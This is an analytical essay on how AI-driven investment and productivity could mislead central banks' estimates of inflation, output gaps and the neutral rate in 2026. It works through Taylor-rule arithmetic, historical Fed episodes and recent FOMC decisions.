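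A central bank could therefore underestimate future capacity during the dip, because it would see no benefit from AI. During the rebound, it might overestimate future capacity by mistaking a one-off jump for a new trend.

Hidden investment distorts measured productivity growth only when it changes. If American firms moved 1% of all working hours into reorganisation this year, measured productivity growth would be about one percentage point too low. If they kept the share at 1% next year, this distortion would disappear from the growth rate, but the measured level of productivity would still be too low.

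The J-curve is hard to confirm as an explanation because we would also expect weak productivity if AI were not very useful. To tell the two apart, economists would need to know how much time firms spend on reorganising. Indirect evidence suggests they have spent little so far. Baslandze and colleagues describe AI use as widespread but shallow, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Firms that have barely changed how they work are unlikely to have made large hidden investments, and growth of 2.1% is not much of a dip. The period of heavy reorganising that lowers measured productivity may still lie ahead.

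Syverson remains hopeful. In a paper published by the think tank EIG (2026), he says AI is plausibly the newest general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and notes that earlier ones led to faster productivity growth, though often only after years. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, likewise expects productivity gains only "in the future", according to Schneider's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (2026).

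### Two BIS findings about jobs

Aldasoro and colleagues report that employment in US sectors highly exposed to AI grew about 0.8 percentage points less than in other sectors. They also find that unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries that were well prepared for AI, but did not change in less prepared countries. They call these early signs, and both results are weaker than they look.

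The American result relies on the share of data scientists in a sector's workforce as its measure of exposure to AI. That identifies industries that work with a lot of data, but not those whose workers AI is most likely to replace. A call centre could have no data scientists and still lose many jobs to AI. The regression also does not control for earlier hiring trends, so a slowdown after rapid hiring in technology firms would look like an effect of AI.

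Even the period is unclear. According to the text, the 0.8 points built up between the third quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but the chart and its notes start in the third quarter of 2024. That works out to 0.4 points a year over the longer period and 0.8 over the shorter one.

The international comparison relies on an index of preparedness that combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. A country can score well without using much AI. In a related chart, the BIS economists put Italy, Spain and Portugal in the less prepared group and Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom in the better prepared one. Tourism, energy costs and mortgage rates affected these countries differently, and any of these differences could explain a gap in unemployment.

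The slowdown in job growth in exposed sectors also seems too small to explain most of the rise in unemployment. If these sectors employ a quarter of all workers, 0.8 points less job growth there means 0.2% fewer jobs in the whole economy. Even if everyone who missed out on those jobs stayed unemployed, that would explain only about a quarter of a 0.75-point rise in unemployment.

Other studies find small or conflicting effects. Carollo and colleagues see some impact on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) also considers the total effect small but thinks AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. Brookings' review of recent work, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are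 premature.

Using the BEA's industry accounts, Highfill and Samuels (2026) even associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. They also find that AI raises productivity, but this result becomes less robust when they change their assumptions about when AI became widespread. With so few years of data, such assumptions can determine the result.

### Slack or a higher u*

Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 4.75%. If u* is still 4%, the economy has spare workers, and a lower interest rate would help them find jobs. If u* has also risen to 4.75% because the unemployed lack the skills employers need, a lower rate would mainly push up wages and prices, and retraining would help more.

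Job vacancies can help distinguish the two. Weak demand raises unemployment and reduces vacancies. When workers and jobs no longer match, unemployment also rises, but vacancies stay high because employers cannot fill them. Economists plot the unemployment and vacancy rates against each other on a Beveridge curve. Weak demand moves an economy along the curve, while worse matching shifts the whole curve outwards.

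Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS use this curve to argue that AI may be creating a skills mismatch, but they interpret its slope inconsistently. In the bulletin they treat a steeper curve in better prepared countries as consistent with worse matching, whereas in the online annex they link worse matching to a flatter curve and low preparedness. Neither slope would settle the question, because worse matching shifts the curve but does not necessarily change its slope. Their charts do show vacancies below their 2023 level in both groups of countries, which points to weaker demand.

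American pay also shows little sign of a higher u*. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%, which implies that hourly pay rose by about 2.9%. If u* had risen well above the actual unemployment rate, employers would probably have had to offer larger increases to find staff. One quarter is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the vacancy data.

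On balance, slack explains the recent rise in unemployment better than a higher u* does. This could change if firms replace more entry-level work with AI. Soto and colleagues note that AI appears to affect young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. People who can't get a first job also miss the training that comes with it, so a temporary shortage of openings could eventually raise u*.

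### Why expectations affect inflation

Suppose AI will raise household income from 100 to 110 in a few years. If people expect this, they may spend 103 now, while the economy can still produce only 100. Prices then rise before productivity does. If nobody expects it, AI first makes production cheaper, and spending rises later, as incomes grow.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of the US economy to compare AI productivity gains that surprise people with gains they expect. In the model, AI raises TFP growth for ten years, by different amounts in different industries, and the central bank follows a standard interest-rate rule. When the gains are a surprise, inflation falls at first and the central bank cuts its rate. Later, higher incomes and investment add to demand, inflation rises moderately, and the rate ends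 up above its starting level. When people expect the gains, inflation rises immediately.

The same technology can therefore require opposite first moves in interest rates. The effect on output also depends on which industries AI improves. For the same rise in total productivity, output grows twice as much when those industries make consumer goods as when they make investment goods, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*.

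*Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, a 2024 policy brief by the BIS economists, described the surprise case as more likely because earlier technologies had followed that path. The July 2026 bulletin put more emphasis on inflation. It added that rising share prices can lead households to spend more even if they don't expect the gains.

Events since 2024 fit the expected case better, but not perfectly. In the model, people who expect to be richer consume more at the expense of investment, so investment is slow to pick up, but actual investment has surged. AI also raises productivity in the model without any investment beforehand, whereas real firms have to build data centres first. The model helps to explain why inflation might rise early, but it is a poor guide to how much.

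Automation could also produce inflation and weak employment together. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, argue that AI raises potential output but moves income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn, so demand may fall short. The Jackpot's blog article of the same name explains why a central bank could not easily fix this. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut pay, so prices have to rise instead.

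The United States in late 2026 had fast productivity growth and high inflation, but unemployment had been only 4.2% in June. Tariffs and oil explain much of the inflation. The theory is therefore more a warning about what could happen than a description of the present.

### Four scenarios for r* in 2040

In its annual report, the BIS projects r* under four scenarios. The model has two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital, and lets AI take over a growing share of tasks.

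| Scenario | Growth | Workers' share of income | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | No large fall | Stays at its level before AI |
| Limited productivity boost | Permanently higher | No large fall | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Falls substantially | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |

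The projections for 2040 all lie between zero and 2%. In the bottleneck scenario, automation moves so much income from workers to investment that firms lose customers, and further automation stops being profitable. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) develops this argument in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*. The BIS says the outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer demand, how soon competition reduces those profits and how fast equipment becomes obsolete, none of which is known yet.

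### Does AI raise r*?

The usual argument that it does starts from saving. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher interest rate. In a standard growth model:

r* = impatience + (dislike of uneven spending × growth in consumption per person)

An extra 0.5 percentage points of growth raises r* by 0.5 points if the middle term is 1, and by a full point if it is 2. More productive capital also leads firms to borrow more, which pushes r* up further. Supporters often cite the late 1990s, when estimates of r* rose along with productivity growth.

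The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth and that the future is fairly certain. The economist Caleb Maresca has shown how much the predicted interest rate depends on such assumptions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumed that households' control of future AI labour would depend on their wealth, and found that interest rates rise substantially before the technology arrives. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

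The bond investor PIMCO also expects r* to fall, at least for some years. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* cites research on long-term bond yields around the release of new AI models and concludes that AI may increase demand for safe assets, as people save in case they lose income. PIMCO manages bonds, which gain value when rates fall, so it has an interest in this view. Bond yields also reflect expected inflation and the compensation investors want for risk, so yields can fall without a fall in r*.

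"What Next for r*?" (Rachel, 2025) estimates that r* in advanced economies fell by about five percentage points over half a century, mainly because of changes in the supply of capital. If AI moves income to wealthy people who save most of it, that supply could grow again and offset the effect of faster growth on r*.

Much of the disagreement concerns the long run. In the short run, building data centres increases the demand for funds, which raises r*. Horwich reports that lower housing investment is offsetting this for now. However, housing investment is weak partly because interest rates are high, and to that extent the offset results from the Fed's policy and is not evidence that r* has stayed low.

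By mid-November the Fed's target range was 3.75% to 4%, which put the real interest rate at roughly 0.6%, up from 0.2% in July. The evidence on AI cannot yet show whether r* is above or below that.

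## How a misread economy becomes a wrong interest rate

The Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates, shows how far an error in inflation, potential output or r* could push a rate off course. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, offered it as an example of the rules that did well in economic models, and found that it closely matched the Fed's decisions between 1987 and 1992:

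interest rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral rate is r* plus inflation. The rule adds half a point to that for each percentage point that inflation is above a 2% target or output is above potential.

Taylor did not want central banks to follow the formula mechanically. Officials would have to judge whether a price rise was temporary and how fast potential output was growing, and they would need more than a simple rule in an emergency such as the 1987 stock market crash. The formula is therefore more useful for measuring the effect of an error than for finding the correct rate.

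### What each error does to the rate

Suppose r* is 1%, inflation is 3.4% and output equals potential. The rule gives 1 + 3.4 + 0.7 + 0, or 5.1%, while the Fed's actual range in July 2026 was 3.5% to 3.75%. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. With Taylor's assumed r* of 2%, it would be 6.1%. The Daily Economy's *Supply Shocks Plus Inflation Bind the Fed's Hands* reported 4.66% in May, using the original version of the rule and the latest data.

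The next table assumes that the central bank sets a rate of 5.1% and shows the rate the rule would have given with the right figures.

| What the central bank got wrong | Rate with the right figures | Error in the 5.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation is 3.1%, not 3.4% | 4.65% | 0.45 points too high |
| Potential output is 1% higher than it thought | 4.6% | 0.5 points too high |
| r* is 1.5%, not 1% | 5.6% | 0.5 points too low |
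| Inflation and potential output | 4.15% | 0.95 points too high |
| Potential output and r* | 5.1% | None |
| All three | 4.65% | 0.45 points too high |

The rule multiplies any error in inflation by one and a half because inflation appears twice in the formula. The faults in the PCE index that the BEA corrected in September added about 0.2 points to inflation, enough to raise the rule's rate by 0.3 points. An analyst who judged output by final sales in mid-2026 would have overstated the output gap by about one percentage point and set the rate 0.5 points too high. A central bank that credited AI with 0.48 points of extra productivity growth a year when the true figure was 0.07 would set the rate 0.6 points too low after three years. Central banks usually change rates in steps of a quarter of a point, so each of these errors equals between one and two and a half steps.

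Revisions to GDP growth affect the rule's interest rate less than their size suggests. The BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, so when it raised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, it raised the level of output by only about 0.2%. That changes the rule's rate by 0.1 percentage points.

Some errors about AI should partly cancel out, because faster productivity growth raises potential output and, on the usual argument, r*. Suppose AI raises annual growth and r* by half a point each, and the central bank notices neither. Missing the rise in r* makes its rate 0.5 points too low from the start. But its estimate of potential output also falls a further 0.5% short each year, which pushes the rate up by another 0.25 points. The rate is therefore too low for the first two years and then too high, by 0.5 points at the end of the fourth year.

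Each one-point change in r* moves the formula's recommended rate by one point, so officials who agree about inflation and employment can still reach opposite conclusions. In *Nonmonetary Forces and Appropriate Monetary Policy*, Miran (2025) used a Taylor rule as a guide and concluded that the Fed's policy was very restrictive. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that he believed tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing r* down. An official who thought AI was pushing r* up could have used the same rule to argue for a higher rate.

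### How the errors would develop

Suppose the central bank overestimates AI's contribution and keeps its rate 0.6 points too low. Households and firms borrow more, and firms compete for workers by raising pay. The bank's estimates still show spare capacity, so the bank attributes the first price rises to oil or memory chips and waits for them to pass.

Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, calculates what happens if the bank never corrects its mistake. Once the economy settles, the real interest rate has to equal r*, so the last two terms of the rule must add to zero. A bank that sees an output gap of minus 1.2% when the true gap is zero ends up with inflation 1.2 points above target, or 3.2%. By the same reasoning, an estimate of r* that is half a point too low leaves inflation one point above target.

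Reacting late makes the problem worse. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) simulates a decade in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual and the central bank follows a Taylor rule adjusted for changes in r*. If the gains keep surprising people, the bank cuts its rate by about 0.75 points. If everyone expects them, people try to spend their future income early, r* rises, and the bank raises its rate by about 0.5 points. Expectations alone therefore change the appropriate rate by about 1.25 points, more than any error in the table.

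The Chicago Fed also simulated a central bank that ignores the rise in r* and waits for inflation to appear. Inflation is then much higher, and the bank eventually has to raise its rate by more than if it had acted at the start. This may explain why expected gains cause inflation immediately in the earlier BIS model, where the central bank follows a standard rule.

These are extreme cases, since real households expect only some of the gains. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, also objected that the wealth effect is small in practice, that people change their spending slowly and that many cannot borrow against future income. The Chicago Fed economists then added slow-changing habits to their model and assumed that about a third of households spend whatever they earn, but the direction of the results did not change.

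Imported servers could lead a central bank that relied on final sales to make the opposite error and set its rate half a point too high. Home builders and ordinary manufacturers would suffer most of the harm, because data-centre investment has responded little to interest rates so far.

By Orphanides's arithmetic, inflation would settle one point below target if the bank kept overestimating the output gap by one point. The bank would normally notice its mistake as inflation fell, but tariffs and oil prices could delay that. Axios described the danger as an accidental recession. A rate half a point too high is unlikely to cause a recession by itself, though it could make a fall in share prices more damaging.

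### The misjudged output gap of the 1970s

American inflation in the 1970s is the best-documented example of rates that were too low because officials overestimated capacity. In today's data, the Fed's rate was well below the Taylor rule for most of the decade, which suggests that following the rule would have prevented much of the inflation. But when Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, recalculated the rule for each quarter from late 1968 to 1979 using only figures that were public at the time, the resulting rates were close to those the Fed had set.

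The figures published at the time greatly overstated spare capacity. The error in the output gap was about two percentage points in 1969 and more than ten by 1975, which made the rule's interest rate about one point too low in 1969 and more than five points too low by 1975. In the two years before inflation surged in 1974, the published data also understated inflation by more than a point, which lowered the rule's rate by a further 1.5 points.

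Underestimates of actual output could account for as much as five points of the error in 1975. Most of the rest came from overestimating potential output. In 1970, after output had grown by 4.2% a year for two decades, officials assumed that potential output would grow by 4.3% a year. They lowered the estimate to 4% in 1974 and to 3% in 1979, each time well after productivity had slowed. They also believed at first that unemployment could fall to 4% without raising inflation, but later estimates put that threshold at about 6%.

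These estimates influenced decisions. In August 1970, with inflation above 4%, the Fed's policy committee split evenly over whether to ease further. One governor supported easing because staff forecasts implied that output would still be 5.5% to 6% below potential the following year, and the committee decided to ease. By Orphanides's arithmetic, a permanent six-point error in estimating how far output is below potential turns a 2% inflation target into 8% inflation.

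Economists dispute how much of the inflation this explains. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, re-examined the question using estimates of full employment from research published in the 1970s. They point out that if the Fed was following such a rule, the rule is a poor guide to policy. Another explanation is that officials thought they could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Orphanides replies that Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed for most of the 1970s, had rejected that idea by the end of the 1960s. Burns later blamed the rise in the natural rate of unemployment and the slowdown in productivity.

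Musalem (2026), the president of the St. Louis Fed, draws a warning about AI from this history in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. He notes that policymakers in the 1970s overestimated growth while blaming inflation on oil. In 2026 an oil shock and hopes of faster growth have again coincided.

AI could cause the same kind of mistake, but inflation like that of the 1970s would require a much larger one. Even the generous assumption about AI in the earlier example produces an error of 1.2% of output after three years, about a tenth of the error in 1975. Officials in the early 1970s also had little reason to doubt their estimates of potential output, because economists broadly agreed about it, whereas estimates of AI's effect vary widely. The Fed also now has a public inflation target, which it did not have then.

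### Greenspan's bet on productivity

In 1996 the Fed nearly made the opposite mistake. Unemployment was falling below the 5.5% to 6% that Fed staff considered consistent with stable inflation, and a substantial minority of the policy committee wanted a higher rate. The productivity data seemed to support them. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first estimates showed annual productivity growth slowing from 3.4% to 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1996.

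Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, did not believe the figures. Wages were rising faster but prices were not, and he thought this was possible only if productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed. He persuaded the committee to keep its rate at 5.25%. Revised data later showed that productivity growth had risen over that year, from 1.6% to 2.5%.

Unemployment fell to 4.7% by December 1997, about a point below the middle of the staff's range. Economists usually assume that one point of unemployment corresponds to 2 to 2.5 points of output, so a central bank that relied on the staff's range would have estimated that output was at least 2% above potential. If output was only at potential, a bank following the Taylor rule would have set its rate at least a point too high.

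This episode supports holding rates steady in a productivity boom, not cutting them, although people often remember it as an argument for low rates. Greenspan left the rate alone while inflation fell, so the real rate rose to about 3% in 1997. The Fed raised its rate slightly that March. It cut the rate in late 1998 because of a financial crisis, not productivity. Kevin Warsh cited the 1990s in support of keeping rates low during the AI boom, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026).

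Al Broaddus, then president of the Richmond Fed, thought productivity might well be accelerating but drew the opposite conclusion. *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (Wolman, 2026) quotes the committee's transcripts. In May 1997 Broaddus argued that real interest rates had to rise because households and firms would borrow against their higher future incomes. A year later he admitted that the inflation he had predicted had not appeared. But by May 1999 Greenspan conceded that colleagues who wanted to lean towards tightening had the stronger arguments, and the Fed raised its rate by a total of 1.75 percentage points starting that June.

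In terms of the Taylor rule, Greenspan had noticed that the output gap was smaller than it looked, and Broaddus had noticed that r* was rising. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed therefore asks whether 2026 is more like 1995, when the productivity gains were a surprise, or 1999, when people expected them and were already spending more.

Greenspan may also have been lucky. Gordon (2005) argues in *What Caused the Decline in US Business Cycle Volatility?* that helpful supply shocks kept inflation low in those years and that Fed policy deserves no credit for the calmer economy. Musalem lists cheaper commodities, growing world trade and shrinking budget deficits among the forces that held prices down, and says these are now absent or have reversed.

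The evidence that convinced Greenspan is also missing in 2026. He saw wages accelerate while inflation stayed low, but now pay growth has been moderate and core inflation more than a percentage point above target. That combination gives no reason to think productivity is growing faster than the data show. St. Louis Fed staff estimated only a 25% probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. AI's gains are not much of a surprise either, since investors have already built them into share prices, and in that respect 1999 is the closer parallel.

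### The case for moving gradually

The BIS economists' advice to be "gradual and data-dependent" has some support in economic theory. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that policymakers who are unsure how strongly a measure works should use less of it. Suppose a central bank wants to reduce demand by 2%. It expects each point on the interest rate to reduce demand by 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If it wants to keep the average squared miss as small as possible, its best move is:

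2 × 1 / (1² + 0.5²) = 1.6 points

Without the uncertainty, the central bank would raise the rate by 2 points. It raises the rate by only 1.6 points because a larger increase could also lead to a larger error.

AI mostly creates another kind of uncertainty, about the current state of the economy. In standard theory, a central bank facing this uncertainty should respond to its best estimate as strongly as if it were certain. But its best estimate may differ from the published one. If half of the variation in published estimates of the output gap is error, a central bank that sees an estimate of 2% should assume the true gap is about 1%. The theory therefore supports a weak response to doubtful estimates of the output gap, but not a slow response to inflation itself.

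The Fed made a similar argument in 2018, when its chair, Jerome Powell, defended gradual rate rises by describing estimates of how the economy works as "hazy" guides, according to Bloomberg's *Powell Doctrine Emerges as Fed Chief Debuts at Jackson Hole*. But a central bank that distrusts its estimates cannot simply watch inflation instead, because inflation may no longer be the first or best sign of an overheating economy, as Powell (2018) added in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*.

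### What waiting for data can and cannot do

More data do not help if every new figure contains the same error. While the software index included flash drives, each month's inflation report repeated the error, and only a change of method could reduce it. Another quarter of Korean GDP data will also not show how much Korean incomes have grown, because measuring that requires a different statistic.

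Time helps to separate demand from supply, but slowly. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said in a speech that telling apart the possible paths for productivity "will likely take years, and not months" (Philadelphia Fed, 2026). Changes of trend are hard to spot because annual growth varies so much. According to *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026), productivity growth has averaged about 3% in good periods and 1.5% in weak ones, but the rate for a single year has ranged from minus 2% to 7%. Forecasters fully recognised the changes of trend in the 1970s, 1990s and 2000s only several years after they began.

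How much harm a central bank does by waiting probably depends on how quickly households and businesses notice the change. Williams simulates a productivity boom in the New York Fed's model. When people recognise the boom gradually, inflation falls and real interest rates rise only later. When they recognise it at once, real rates rise immediately and inflation falls by less than a tenth of a point. He did not test a slow central bank, but these results suggest that one would do less harm if households were also slow to notice the boom.

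People may have recognised the AI productivity boom before it began. Share prices and investment rose well before there was clear evidence of faster productivity growth. A central bank that waits for that evidence could therefore act too late to restrain spending.

Gradual moves also become harmful if people start to expect more inflation. If a central bank raises its rate by 0.25 points while expected inflation rises by 0.5 points, the real interest rate falls by 0.25 points, which loosens policy. Williams (2025) concludes in *Uncertainty and Robust Monetary Policy* that central banks should respond more strongly to inflation when expectations could drift.

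Musalem would act against inflation first and cut rates later if AI's productivity gains appear. He warns that keeping rates too low could raise long-term borrowing costs, because investors would want compensation for higher inflation. In May he thought longer-term inflation expectations were creeping up, but the Fed's minutes for September described them as stable. As long as they remain stable, a central bank can move in small steps. But a long period of inflation above target makes that stability less certain, and the BIS economists do not discuss this risk when they recommend gradual moves.

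### Rules that respond to changes

A central bank can avoid some of these errors by using a "difference rule", which tells it how much to change its current rate instead of what the rate should be. Orphanides (2026), in *Future of the Fed*, gives a version that amounts to:

change in interest rate = θ × (forecast inflation − target) + θ × (forecast growth − trend growth)

The number θ sets the strength of the response. The formula starts from the current rate, so it does not require r*. It does not require the level of potential output either. If the central bank's estimate is 1% too low both this year and next, the error cancels out when the bank calculates the change. A similar rule can use the change in unemployment, which avoids estimating u*.

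This type of rule also partly protects against errors in price indexes. Inflation plus real growth roughly equals the growth of GDP at current prices. If the GDP price index overstates inflation by 0.2 points, it understates real growth by the same amount, and the errors cancel because the rule gives inflation and growth equal weight. In the Taylor rule, most of the error would remain. The protection is weaker if the central bank measures inflation with the PCE index, which does not cover all of GDP.

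The rule still requires an estimate of trend growth, which AI may be changing. If AI raises trend growth from 2% to 2.5% and the central bank fails to notice, the rule keeps pushing the rate up until inflation is half a point below target. The rule is also slow to correct a rate that started out wrong, because it reacts only when the forecasts for inflation or growth move. During an investment boom, the growth forecast depends on how long technology companies keep spending.

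Williams (2025) says difference rules perform very well when uncertainty about r* and u* is very high, and a mixture of a difference rule and a Taylor rule works well when that uncertainty is lower. He accepts that a policy designed to withstand bad estimates gives slightly worse results when the estimates are good, and compares this loss to the cost of insurance.

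## How central banks have read the boom in 2026

The Federal Reserve's policy committee set its rate meeting by meeting in 2026 and did not adopt a difference rule or any other formula. Kevin Warsh became the Fed's chair in May. In his August speech to the annual Jackson Hole conference, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said he would like to rely on something like a Taylor rule, but that economists do not yet understand the economy well enough. The committee met three times between July and October and changed its rate once.

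| Meeting | Decision | Vote | Latest published core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 July | Hold at 3.5–3.75% | 9–3, with three for a rise | 3.4% |
| 15–16 September | Raise to 3.75–4% | Unanimous | 3.3% |
| 27–28 October | Hold at 3.75–4% | 10–2, with two for a rise | 3.0% |

The last column is not fully comparable, because the BEA changed its methods between the September and October meetings.

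### The reasons for each decision

Fed staff attributed the past year's rise in inflation to tariffs, the war with Iran and demand from the AI buildout, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026). The Fed had already linked chip and software prices to data centres in its July report to Congress. Policymakers agreed that inflation was too high but disagreed about AI's part in it. Several thought AI had raised prices only in a few categories. Several others thought it was already raising prices more widely by adding to total demand, or soon would. A few thought it was too early to tell. Officials could therefore accept the same published data and still disagree about whether to raise rates.

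The staff expected GDP growth to have slowed in the second quarter, but they noted that private final sales had picked up and often give a better signal of the economy's momentum than GDP. The first GDP estimate was weak, as expected, but the BEA later raised it.

Every member voted for the September rise, the first in three years, although President Trump wanted lower rates (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). Warsh attributed the rise to a strengthening economy, inflation above target and geopolitical "hot spots" (EY, *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*). He did not list AI separately, but in August he had estimated that it accounted for more than half of the year's growth in business investment, so it was part of the strengthening economy.

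Warsh also said the committee was removing "a dose of accommodation", whereas its policy had previously been described as "modestly restrictive". The real interest rate was about 0.3% just before the rise, so the new wording makes sense only if r* is above that. The committee had in effect taken a position on r* while economists still disagreed about whether AI raises or lowers it.

The Fed's committee held its rate in October to allow "the accumulation of more information" (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). Governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack voted for another rise. Warsh said his colleagues thought the "monetary medicine" was starting to work but had reached no firm conclusion (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

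The 10–2 vote understates the disagreement. Nineteen policymakers take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote. Some of the 19 wanted a rate rise, and a few who supported the pause thought it was "a close call" (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*).

The AI boom gave the committee reasons both to wait and to raise rates. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the minutes, many policymakers wanted to see whether demand for AI investment would last, and to watch financing conditions, geopolitics and the effects of September's rate rise. Many also thought demand from the buildout was outrunning supply and raising the price of consumer technology, and several saw the pressure spreading to other industries.

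Almost all of the 19 Fed policymakers expected further rate rises to be appropriate. By 18 November, investors put the probability of a rise at the mid-December meeting at nearly 95% (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed minutes*).

### Warsh's argument for lower rates

Warsh has argued that AI could make the economy more efficient, which would let it grow faster without more inflation and might allow the Fed to lower its rate (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). At his confirmation hearing, Warsh stressed large gains in supply and a more limited effect on demand, according to David Doyle of the financial group Macquarie, cited in InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’*.

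The argument depends on AI raising supply by more than demand, since otherwise it creates no slack, and so far demand has risen first.

Warsh has been careful about timing. At the hearing he said that AI might ease inflation but that the Fed lacked the data to count on it, according to MeriTalk. He has said that the recent strength in productivity predates any gains from AI, Newsquawk reports. At Jackson Hole he came close to the BIS economists' argument when he said that "all we observe directly is activity" and that the Fed has to infer what is happening to supply. He has not voted for a rate cut since becoming chair.

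In November Warsh described three scenarios. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) notes that they are illustrations, not forecasts. In the best one, workers and owners of capital share the gains from higher productivity, and the economy grows quickly with nearly full employment. In the second, growth is also fast, but automation raises unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI investment earns less than investors expected, share prices fall and the economy slows.

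Only the third scenario clearly calls for lower rates. In the first, faster growth would probably raise r*. In the second, lower rates would help people who are out of work because demand is weak, but not those whose skills employers no longer need.

Warsh did not mention inflation in that speech, although many of his colleagues were blaming AI for part of it. At his first meeting as chair, in June, most policymakers already thought that strong AI investment was helping the economy grow faster than its potential and could make inflation more persistent, according to Newsquawk (2026). Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) reports that others were more confident that falling energy prices would bring inflation down.

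Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, raised a more basic objection in November. If AI permanently raises productivity growth, firms will want to invest and borrow more, which could push interest rates up even if inflation falls. So even if Warsh is right about productivity, his conclusion about rates could be wrong.

The best argument on Warsh's side is that inflation caused by low rates eventually appears in the data, whereas the productivity lost when firms abandon projects never does. Gomes, who makes this point, cites a 2018 paper by Patrick Moran and Albert Queralto in which monetary policy affects how much firms innovate and therefore how productive they become. Raising rates too far does cause this loss, but AI investment has so far responded little to interest rates, so most of the abandoned projects would probably be in other industries.

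### Trimmed-mean and median inflation

The Fed's policymakers also disagreed about how to measure underlying inflation. Core inflation always leaves out food and energy, while trimmed-mean and median measures leave out whichever prices changed most. Economists calculate these measures by sorting categories of spending by price change. They get the trimmed mean by discarding a fixed share of spending at each end of the list and averaging the rest. The median is the price change of the category in the middle, with half of all spending on either side.

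The Dallas Fed's trimmed mean discards 24% of spending at the bottom of the range of price changes and 31% at the top, which leaves 45%, according to Continuum Economics' *Slicing and dicing US inflation*. The table applies these cuts to an invented basket of five items.

| Item | Share of spending | Price change | Share that stays in the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 20% | −1% | 0% |
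| Clothing | 20% | 1% | 16% |
| Rent | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Restaurant meals | 20% | 3% | 9% |
| Software | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The ordinary average is 3%, the median is 2% and the trimmed mean is about 1.8%. The median and trimmed mean would have these same values whether software prices had risen by 4% or by 40%.

Trimming therefore protects against some errors in price indexes. If flash drives push the software index to the top of the list, the trimmed mean drops it even if nobody has noticed the mistake. But it also drops genuine increases, such as an 18% rise in laptop prices caused by a memory shortage, which households still have to pay.

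The Dallas Fed also trims more from the top of the list than from the bottom, because very large price falls have historically been more common than very large rises. Continuum Economics warns that the measure can come out too low when that pattern no longer holds. In the example, trimming equal shares from both ends would give 2% instead of 1.8%. AI may have weakened the pattern. Software prices used to fall by about 5% a year, which put them near the bottom of the list, but in early 2026 they moved to the top.

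In June 2026 the main measures ranged from close to the Fed's target to well above it:

| Measure | Method | Inflation over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Core PCE | Leaves out food and energy | 3.3% |
| Atlanta Fed sticky core CPI | Tracks prices that firms change rarely | 2.8% |
| New York Fed multivariate core trend | Estimates the lasting trend that different sectors share | 2.8% |
| Cleveland Fed median PCE | Takes the middle category | 2.7% |
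| Dallas Fed trimmed-mean PCE | Averages the middle 45% of spending | 2.2% |

Errors in the PCE index explain little of this range. Core PCE inflation was 1.1 points above the Dallas measure, while the errors that the BEA corrected in September added only about 0.2 points. Most of the gap comes from a choice about how much weight to give unusually large price changes, so a better index would not remove it.

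In the Taylor rule, choosing 2.2% instead of 3.3% lowers the interest rate by 1.65 percentage points, more than six of the Fed's usual quarter-point steps. The AI-related measurement errors all have much smaller effects.

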